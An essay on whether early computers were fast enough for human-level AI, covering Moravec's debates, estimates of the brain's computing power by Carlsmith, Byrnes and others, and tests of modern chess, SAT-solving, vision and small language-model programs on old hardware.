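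Moravec estimated that giving all of AI's equipment to 1% of its sites would increase those sites' computing power a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. He expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, progress would still be faster, because a hundredth of the researchers would share a tenth of the money, giving each ten times as much.

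Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few people suddenly received enormous computers, but he still thought computing power determined the pace of progress at the time. He added that ten researchers were too few to do all the necessary trial and error, which would mean that the number of researchers also limited progress.

Hanson's second objection was to Moravec's choice of fields. Moravec's examples of progress that followed hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought processor speed limited progress in them. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew. Faster computers might do little to help with those problems.

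Moravec thought these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by concentrating on conscious reasoning. He believed most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed that larger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering.

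The two sides also disagreed about how much knowledge AI needed. Minsky and Papert had guessed that a powerful intelligence could get by in the real world with fewer than a million statements. At a hundred characters each, a million statements would take up about 100 megabytes, which is a ten-thousandth of a terabyte but about eighty-five times the main memory of a PDP-10. Even on this smaller estimate, memory might have been a problem, because most of the statements would have had to be on disk or tape.

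Hanson's point about researchers' choice of fields weakens Moravec's evidence, but it supports a version of the flinching argument. If researchers avoided vision and speech because computers were too slow, they were rejecting whole subjects, not just individual designs. Someone who never worked on vision would be unlikely to think of, let alone write down, a vision program that needed a thousand times more computing power.

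### Whether the belief kept the machines small

McCarthy clearly believed that existing computers were fast enough, and most AI researchers clearly used small ones. It is less clear how much that belief led researchers to use small computers. In 1998 Moravec considered it only a minor cause. In the 1978 version of his essay, he had suggested instead that having small computers led researchers to become content with them. He wrote that many people in the early days suspected their machines were much too small, but that later researchers ignored the problem, partly because they could do nothing about it and partly because they feared that raising it would make AI look impractical and reduce their funding.

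The Dartmouth proposal partly fits both accounts. McCarthy and his co-authors admitted in 1955 that computers might be inadequate, as the early researchers in Moravec's account did. But they already thought programming was the bigger problem, so McCarthy's view can't have come from the fall in AI budgets, which happened much later.

Laboratory accounts and grant applications could help to settle whether lack of money or the belief that AI did not need larger computers kept laboratories from getting them. If money was the problem, the records should show that funders refused applications for larger computers. If the belief was the problem, such applications should be rare, and laboratories with money to spare should have spent it on staff or more small machines. Without such records, the case for the belief's influence rests largely on Moravec, who took one side of the argument. In *Robot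 Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled McCarthy's view as the orthodoxy of the early 1970s and said McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec's argument doesn't seem to have reached everyone it might have helped. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes Samuel Albanie, who spent months designing elaborate network structures in an Oxford vision group. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more compute beat his approach. He came across Moravec's 1976 essay only after that. This is one anecdote, and Albanie found the essay quickly once he looked.

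It is also uncertain whether larger computers would have worked. Moravec noted that mobile robots couldn't reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across the country by 1998, after computing power had started to rise. This fits his theory, but researchers had also had another decade to develop ideas. Włodzisław Duch, another participant in the 1998 exchange, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. The project had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and in his view not much came of it. But it relied heavily on logic programming, so its disappointing results may be stronger evidence against that method than against the value of computing power in general.

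Even a laboratory that agreed with Moravec might have found his advice hard to follow. In 1978 he predicted that within ten years $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, each slightly less powerful than a PDP-10. At the prices he later gave for the late 1980s, $1 million bought about a hundred workstations, each of roughly that power. The comparison is a little unfair, because his forecast started from the bulk price of bare processors and memory, and a workstation is a complete computer. But on his later figures, $1 million would not buy the computing power he had predicted for 1988 until shortly after 2000.

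## Estimates of the computing power a human-level system needs

Moravec's claim that the computers of 1976 had a millionth of the brain's power depended on his estimate of the brain's power, which he later raised a hundredfold. Other estimates range from about 10¹² to 10²¹ operations a second. Nearly all of them are estimates of the compute needed to run a system that matches an adult brain.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs from a single example. If 100,000 bricks would do the job of that bridge, a better design might still use far fewer. A good estimate of the brain's computation could therefore show that the computers of some year were fast enough for human-level AI, but not that slower computers were too slow.

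### Moravec's three figures

Moravec began by estimating how often the brain's components switch and comparing this with switching in computer circuits. This gave a figure of about 10¹² operations a second, which he first wrote up in 1974. He recalled thinking that a million of Intel's new single-chip computers might together reach that speed, after ten years of work on the scale of the Apollo programme. The weakness of the method is that the same number of switches can do very different amounts of useful work, depending on how they are arranged.

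In the mid-1980s he turned to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and engineers had written robot vision programs that did some of the same work, so he could compare nerve tissue with computer instructions directly. Moravec gave the full calculation in his 1998 book:

1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each reports changes of light in one patch of the image, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement.
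2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second.

For the fourth step, Moravec first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A later version, which the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes, scales by weight. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of circuitry, and Moravec rounded the result up to the same 100 million MIPS.

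| Period | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching events | 10¹² |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Late 1990s | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |

If the brain's power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS, the 1 MIPS machines that AI researchers used until 1990 had a hundred-millionth of it. This estimate assumes very efficient software. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

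Anders Sandberg criticised Moravec's scaling from retina to brain in the same 1998 exchange in which Hanson questioned Moravec's history. Sandberg argued that volumes of such different tissues aren't comparable, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, but a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate, so on this argument the figure would be too large. His stronger argument was that the retina has to be flat, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may fit more computation into the same space.

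Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one, so computation should scale with volume. He admitted that the retina might not be typical. It may do more computation than most neural tissue because vision is so important, or less because it has to be thin and transparent.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is a weak check, since nobody had measured that efficiency, and the same comparison with a better chess program would give a lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

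A more serious problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that it can also anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Estimates based on recent neural networks that predict the retina's output are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the method. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight, partly because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

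### Simulating neurons

Another method is to count the signals a brain simulation would have to process, rather than compare the brain with existing programs. Sandberg grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons and rounded the number of columns to 10⁸. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. With 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

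Dividing 30 billion by 100 gives 3 × 10⁸ columns before rounding. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, using the unrounded figure would make the total nine times larger.

J. Storrs Hall also arrived at 10¹⁶, starting from individual neurons. In *Beyond AI* (2007), which he quoted in a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10,000 connections each and 100 firings a second. He divided the result, 10¹⁷, by ten because these were maximum values and the brain doesn't always run at full power. Hall thought slow computers had also biased AI researchers towards algorithms that run quickly on a single processor. This is close to the flinching argument, though he gave no examples of neglected algorithms.

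Carlsmith, who investigated the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts, assumed a much lower average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 times a second per neuron. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The same range allows 100 to 1 million FLOP/s for determining when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires.

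This budget also has to cover learning and the brain's other forms of signalling, such as slower chemical ones. Carlsmith thought it probably does, because many of these processes are slower or less precise than ordinary firing. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is under a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

Each of these calculations depends on how much detail a simulation can leave out. The forum discussion *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* quotes a 1985 *Byte* article in which John Stevens wrote that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate one retinal nerve cell completely for a hundredth of a second. If "several" means three and the machine performed 10⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of the original Cray-1, simulating one cell in real time takes about 2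 × 10¹² operations a second. Ten million such cells would need 2 × 10¹⁹, which is 20 billion times Moravec's estimate for the whole retina. Almost nobody thinks a useful imitation of the retina needs all that detail, but neuroscientists don't know exactly which details can be left out.

Two other approaches avoid modelling neurons. One starts from the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than this, but it isn't a strict limit, because the brain's operations might not resemble FLOP.

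The other approach measures communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* observes that the brain spends a substantial part of its energy moving signals. AI Impacts estimated the brain's traffic at 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ signals across connections a second, and found that large supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each comparable unit of traffic. A computer with the brain's traffic and that ratio would run at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, the ratio reflects how engineers build supercomputers, and the brain may need much less arithmetic for the same traffic.

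### Working back from existing programs

People can also take a program that does something the brain does, guess what share of the brain does the same job, and scale up the program's computing power to match the whole brain. Moravec's retina method is an early example, and a newer version can use neural networks that recognise images.

Carlsmith based one estimate on EfficientNet-B2, a network that needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image. At ten images a second, roughly the human rate, it uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumed that fully matching human performance would take a hundred times more, and that people use between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain for the task. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called his values for the extra computing needed to match people and for the share of the visual cortex involved "very made-up", and other reasonable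 guesses gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Eric Drexler reached a lower figure in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. He compared the brain with a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu, needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s, a millionth of that capacity. If people use about a thousandth of the brain to recognise speech, the computer is equivalent to a thousand brains, and one brain to 10¹² FLOP/s. Drexler's examples together suggested that the computer had at least ten times the brain's capacity, so matching the brain would take at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

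In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler held that language models strengthen this conclusion because they extend the comparison to more clearly cognitive tasks. But the method can only use tasks that programs already do. In 2019 those were presumably the tasks that suited computers best. The calculation left out tasks that no program could do with little computing power, so they could not raise the average. This probably makes Drexler's estimate too low for the brain as a whole, though nobody knows by how much.

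### One gaming card

The neuroscientific estimates are higher than necessary if AI developers can learn how the brain's methods work and implement them efficiently on computer chips. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough for a system as capable and as fast as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that developers had already spent about three years making the system efficient. The first version might need far more computing power.

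Steven Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of signals. He thought 10¹⁴ synapses a better figure than 10¹⁵, which gave at most 10¹⁴ signals a second, and he thought 1 FLOP per signal was enough. He would then have divided the result by perhaps 100, because running the brain's methods directly should take much less computation than simulating the neurons that run them. He did not justify the exact factor, but he regarded 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, which is slightly more than the card's 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

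In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, but 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s had run imperfect imitations that played the same games. The perfect copy therefore needed about a hundred times the clock speed of an adequate one. The example illustrates the principle well, but people had complete consoles to take apart and test, and nobody understands the brain nearly so well.

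Memory is a harder problem for Byrnes's estimate. He originally argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. In June 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also admitted that he had confused the information a brain stores with the capacity it needs for learning. A brain or neural network may need room to track a vast number of possible ideas about the world, most of which turn out to be wrong.

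Byrnes kept his estimate of 75% after these corrections, saying he had already allowed for such doubts. But the card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system that needed 100 gigabytes would not fit on it without some further technique.

One critic in the comments argued that graphics cards are also badly suited to brain-like networks. Most pairs of neurons aren't connected, but a card that multiplies full grids of numbers also processes the zeros that represent missing connections. On the critic's figures, this raises the requirement from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Even if the card could skip the zeros, it would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes a second from memory and can fetch only 10¹², so the system would need 100 cards. Byrnes disagreed because he thought the system could store its knowledge much more compactly than the brain does. Nobody has written such software, which may be why the two sides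 couldn't settle the disagreement.

### How many machines the estimates imply

The table below divides the estimates by the speed of an RTX 4090. It uses both the ordinary speed that Byrnes quoted and the peak speed for AI work, which relies on less precise arithmetic and is listed as 1.32 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in *Computer performance by orders of magnitude*. Newer cards are faster, but doubling the speed would change the results little. The last column shows how many systems could run at once on 100,000 data-centre chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total. AI companies now have larger clusters than this.

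The table counts one instruction as one FLOP, a rough conversion that is acceptable because the estimates differ by factors of ten. It also includes Ray Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ and a median forecast that Byrnes found in 2023 on Metaculus, a prediction site, of the computing power a human-level system will need five years after its first demonstration.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cards at ordinary speed | Cards at peak AI speed | Systems on the cluster |
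|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 million |
| Moravec, mid-1980s; bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 million |
| Moravec, 1998; upper figures from Drexler and Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 | 0.08 | 1 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 | 0.8 | 100,000 |
| Sandberg, 1998; Hall | 10¹⁶ | 120 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 240 | 15 | 5,000 |
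| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 76 | 1,000 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 | 230 | 330 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 12 million | 760,000 | 0.1 |

A desktop computer could do the arithmetic for a human-level system if Moravec's, Drexler's or Byrnes's estimate is right. Under Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, the card would have to sustain its peak speed, which it rarely does in real programs. Under Sandberg's, Hall's and Kurzweil's estimates, the system would need a rack of machines. But under every estimate except the last, the cluster could run hundreds of such systems or more, so a hardware overhang would exist today if the missing software needed about as much computing power as the brain.

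Running a human-level system on a desktop seems much less likely when memory is counted instead of arithmetic. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which would fill the memory of more than 4,000 of these cards. Byrnes's revised upper limit of 100 gigabytes would need only five. Their memory estimates differ a thousandfold, although their arithmetic estimates are the same.

Language models have the same imbalance. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model performs roughly two FLOP per parameter (a number set during training). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and so needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An RTX 4090 could in principle do the arithmetic for more than 200 tokens a second. But the parameters take up 700 gigabytes at full precision and perhaps 100 when compressed, so they don't fit in the card's memory.

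Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3 to test whether the brain gets more out of each operation. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex does comparable work with language, and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that tenth uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He put a comparable step of GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much, though a commenter thought 8 × 10¹¹ was closer. The comparison depends heavily on treating one step of GPT-3 as a thought, but it doesn't suggest that the brain needs vastly fewer operations for the same work.

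The leading AI companies mostly don't publish the size of their current models, so a comparison with them has to use hypothetical numbers. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and produces 50 tokens a second. It performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which matches Moravec's estimate for the human brain and is little more than one gaming card can perform. But storing the parameters at one byte each takes the memory of 42 cards. To serve a single user, the model must also read all its parameters 50 times a second, which takes the combined memory bandwidth of 50 cards. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic and the reading but not the storage.

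### Training estimates

Training compute has to be estimated separately from the compute needed to run a system, because the ratio between them varies widely. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image network that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it uses to classify a picture.

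The human brain suggests a much smaller ratio between the computation needed to train a system and the computation needed to run it for a year. Byrnes points out that raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with Holden Karnofsky's claim that the equivalent ratio for AI might be several hundred million. If the ratio were 20, anyone who could run a human-level system on a gaming PC could also train one within a year on a few dozen such PCs.

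Twenty years is about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP by age twenty. GPT-3's training used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range, but did not produce anything like a competent engineer. The brain may learn much more from each operation, or evolution may have done much of the learning before the child was born, in which case the twenty years are only the end of a much longer training run.

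In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for such possibilities. In her report, usually known as "biological anchors", she considers several quantities that might indicate how much training compute human-level AI needs. The lowest is the computation in one human lifetime, and the highest is the computation in the evolution of nervous systems. Between them are estimates for training a neural network about as large as the brain, and for one whose parameters hold about as much information as the human genome. Cotra gave most weight to the brain-sized networks. She then estimated when developers could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

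Cotra reportedly gave about even odds that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough to train a human-level system with the methods of 2020. That is more than a hundred billion times the estimate for the brain's computation during childhood, a gap much wider than the range of estimates for running such a system. So people who agreed on the brain's computing power could still disagree widely about when anyone could afford to build its equivalent.

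### Can the brain tell us about a different design?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected forecasts of AI based on the brain's computing power. He argued that the arrival of AI depends on how fast computers improve, how fast knowledge about intelligence improves, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. People can chart the improvement in computers, but progress in knowledge is hard to measure, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power AI would need at each level. They can't get that figure from the brain, because the brain is one design and engineers will probably use another.

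Yudkowsky was confident that a good enough design would need less computation than the brain, partly because slow neurons have to do many things at once, as in his fuzzy-hashing example. Someone building a word processor from parts that slow might need a billion of them, but that wouldn't mean word processing requires a billion processors. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he went further and said he wouldn't be surprised if people could get human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of progress. This is close to McCarthy's view of the computers of the 1970s, though Yudkowsky allowed much more time for the ideas to arrive.

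Carl Shulman defended Moravec in the discussion that followed, while agreeing that AI takes labour and time as well as computing power. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so a forecaster who could follow only one should follow computing power. He thought Moravec's method looked rather good in hindsight. AI capabilities were years behind Moravec's forecasts, partly because hardware had improved more slowly than Moravec expected, but an AI boom that relied on enormous amounts of computation had arrived at about the scale Moravec had indicated. Another participant objected that a steady number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year, so slow growth in their number doesn't mean that ideas contributed little.

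Others thought Yudkowsky had been unfair, because his imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, whereas the real Moravec had mainly predicted affordable hardware. The hardware prediction held up at first. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. It exceeded 10¹³ operations a second, Moravec's 1980s estimate for the brain, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Either 10¹³ was too low, or the world had enough computing power for at least one such program long before anyone knew how to write it.

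Yudkowsky's objection seems decisive against predicting the arrival date of AI directly from a chart of computer speeds. It is weaker against using the estimates to judge how good the missing ideas would have had to be. A 1 MIPS computer of the 1970s was between ten million and a hundred billion times slower than Carlsmith's range for the brain. For McCarthy to be right that such a machine was fast enough, either a program could match human intelligence with at least ten million times less computation than those estimates, or the estimates are far too high.

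## New programs on old computers

Wherever a good modern program exists, people can test McCarthy's claim that old computers were fast enough. They run the program on an old machine, or on a new one slowed to the same speed, and compare it with the best software the old machine had in its day. If the modern program can do something the old software couldn't, the old machine had enough compute to run a program for that task and lacked only the program.

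A failed test is harder to interpret, because the modern program may need memory or processor instructions that the old machine lacks, and a program written for that machine from the start might have done better. Even a successful test doesn't account for the computing power used to develop the program.

### Chess at the speed of a 486

Chess suits this kind of test because it has a long record of programs and a consistent scale for comparing them. The Elo system rates each player, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score. A player rated 100 higher should take about 64% of the points, and one rated 400 higher about 91%. Garry Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 when Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

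In 2020 hippke tested Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 that uses conventional search and no neural network. To simulate the old computers, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, and had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. hippke then used published speed tests to convert positions roughly to MIPS, and MIPS to the year when desktop computers reached that speed.

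At 2019 speeds and tournament time limits, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a 1997 desktop computer with a 300 MHz Pentium II, it reached about 3,000, according to hippke's follow-up post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994.

Stockfish needed about 1/44,000 of the computing power that Moravec estimated for Deep Blue to play about as well. The ratio is rough because Deep Blue relied on 480 special chess chips. Moravec's comparison with Deep Blue implied that Kasparov used his brain for chess at an efficiency of about one in thirty. The same comparison with Stockfish would give about one in 1.5 million.

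AI Impacts notes that desktop chess programs overtook the best human in 2006 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, when Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. By hippke's figures, better programs could have done so about twelve years earlier, in 1994.

Tests on real machines give some support to the simulation. In the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, hammerklavier described getting Stockfish 6 to run on such machines after more than two years of trying. A 33 MHz 486 examined about 1,000 positions a second, or 180,000 in a three-minute move, and a 133 MHz processor of the same family examined 1,400 to 2,000 a second. In another thread, *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (2020), a participant reported that a 2020 version of Stockfish, averaging about 187,000 positions a move, beat a program rated above 2,800 by 70.5 to 29.5.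 That score implies a lead of about 150 points, and so a rating of about 2,950, which fits reasonably well with 2,850 for the older Stockfish 8 that hippke used.

The date is less certain than the rating. hippke allowed for an error of a factor of a few in matching old speeds to years, which would move the date by two or three years if computers double in speed every eighteen months. The simulated machine also had 1 gigabyte of memory, more than a hundred times as much as a typical 486, but hippke estimated that memory changes this kind of program's rating by only a few points. The comparison with human players also assumes that a rating earned against programs is equivalent to one earned against people.

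None of this supports McCarthy's claim about 1970s computers, which were nearly seventy times slower than the 486. hippke found that modern software has less of an advantage on 386 computers, the generation before the 486, because a very slow machine can't do much with any program. In figures hippke collected for another program, Houdini 3, cutting the positions examined per move from 256,000 to 4,000, a factor of sixty-four, lowered its rating by about 1,200 points. A similar loss would take Stockfish from Kasparov's level to about 1,650, an ordinary rating for a club player. A program written for a 1 MIPS machine would presumably do better, but nobody has shown that it could play like a world champion.

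### Separating better ideas from bigger computers

Some of a modern program's advantage over an older one comes from being designed for modern computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate this effect from general improvements in software.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. The first would use the old program's hardware, and the tester would reduce the new program's computing power until the two played equally well. This would measure progress at the level of play the old program was built for. The second would use new hardware, and the tester would increase the old program's computing power until it caught up. That result would also reflect the new program's adaptation to bigger computers.

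Christiano later concluded from hippke's data that a team with twenty years of extra chess ideas could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. A factor of fifty equals about eight and a half years of hardware progress at an eighteen-month doubling time. Computing became more than a thousand times cheaper over the same twenty years, so by this measure hardware contributed more. But if the goal is to match the chess programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because no practical amount of computing power would make the 1995 program play that well. The fiftyfold figure is more useful here because it estimates how much better software could have helped people with 1995 computers.

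hippke also tried old programs on new hardware, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest in the 1980s and 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish 14, which shows that the gap is huge but not how huge. A closer contest was more informative. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster. hippke concluded that algorithms explained 50–70% of the improvement over those eight years, at least in very fast games. Over longer periods and in several fields, *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49–94% of improvement to computing power.

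Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a similar test on a real old computer. They used SAT solvers, programs that look for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true, or prove that there are none. Each solver had fifteen minutes for each of 200 problems, on a Pentium III from 1999 and on a Xeon from 2019. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

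| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The old computer solved far more problems with new solvers than with solvers of its own generation. New solvers on the old computer also did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. However, developers had often tuned their solvers on this set of problems, which probably favoured the recent ones.

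New software alone added 41 solved problems and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138. The recent solvers may be especially good at using fast machines. Fichte and colleagues suspected this of MapleSat19, which solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three recent solvers on the old one. The counts could also be the same if the set just contained many problems that were slightly too hard for either improvement alone.

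### Neural networks on old machines

Chess programs that use neural networks seem to lose more playing strength than conventional ones when they run on slow computers. hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 could reach the same rating with about half the computing power.

Memory is a more basic obstacle. Stockfish has included a small neural network since version 12, and participants in the 486 thread put its size at about 20 megabytes. A typical 486 had 4 to 8 megabytes of memory, though Zenmastur (2020) replied that an unusually well-equipped one could have held the network. Another participant suggested shrinking the network to fit the machine, and thought this might be the best way to play chess on any computer going back to the 1960s. No one in the thread tested the idea.

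A network that reads handwritten digits is a better test because it covers training as well as running. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained it in 1989 on 7,291 small images of digits from postal codes, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. He then added techniques invented since 1989 one after another, keeping the network the same size, and counted its mistakes on 2,007 other images.

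| Version, each including the changes above it | Passes through the training images | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern way of scoring errors during training | 23 | 87 |
| Modern method of adjusting the network | 23 | 72 |
| Images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Parts of the network switched off at random during training, and a simpler response function | 80 | 32 |

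The final version made about 60% fewer mistakes and took no longer to classify a digit. Training it in 1989 would have taken almost twelve days instead of three, which would still have been practical for a laboratory. The comparison isn't exact, because the original images are apparently lost and Karpathy used shrunken images from a later collection instead.

Karpathy soon ran out of improvements. A miniature version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did worse than the 1989 design at this size. He wrote that several other well-known inventions matter mainly in much larger networks. More training images did help, and the modernised network made only 24 mistakes when trained on 50,000. He thought further large gains would have needed a bigger computer.

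Hobbyists have also run small language models on real computers from the 1990s. Yeo (2025) adapted a program by Karpathy to work under DOS, the operating system of early PCs. EXO Labs, an AI company, ran models on a Windows 98 machine and published the results in *Running Llama on Windows 98*. *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* (Tom's Hardware) gives that machine's clock speed as 350 MHz. The table shows speeds in tokens per second.

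| Computer | 260,000 parameters | 15 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 2.08 | No result |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 39.31 | 1.03 |

A 200-token story takes nearly eight minutes at 0.43 tokens a second. EXO Labs estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters, still small by current standards, would produce one token every 108 seconds on the Pentium II. The machine couldn't hold the whole model in memory, so EXO Labs extrapolated from part of the model and the speed of the disk.

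These small models write simple children's stories. Karpathy trained them on stories from *TinyStories* (2023), which use only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from these stories to write several paragraphs of fluent, consistent text. A laptop from 1996 therefore had enough computing power to run a program that writes short stories, though slowly.

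### The cost of finding the program

The main objection to all these tests is that modern programs contain the results of computation that nobody could have done in the past. Christiano recognised this and wanted the chess experiment to exclude any stored knowledge that would have taken too much computation to produce on the old hardware, such as tables of solved endgames and rules of thumb learned from huge numbers of games. hippke left out the endgame tables, which are worth about 50 points, and the opening books, which are worth less.

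That doesn't remove the computation that went into tuning the search. According to a participant in the forum thread *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, Stockfish's developers test changes in games that give each side ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. In those games Stockfish searches about as deeply as it would on a 486 at tournament speed. So the developers have, in effect, been tuning a program for the 486 with computers thousands of times faster.

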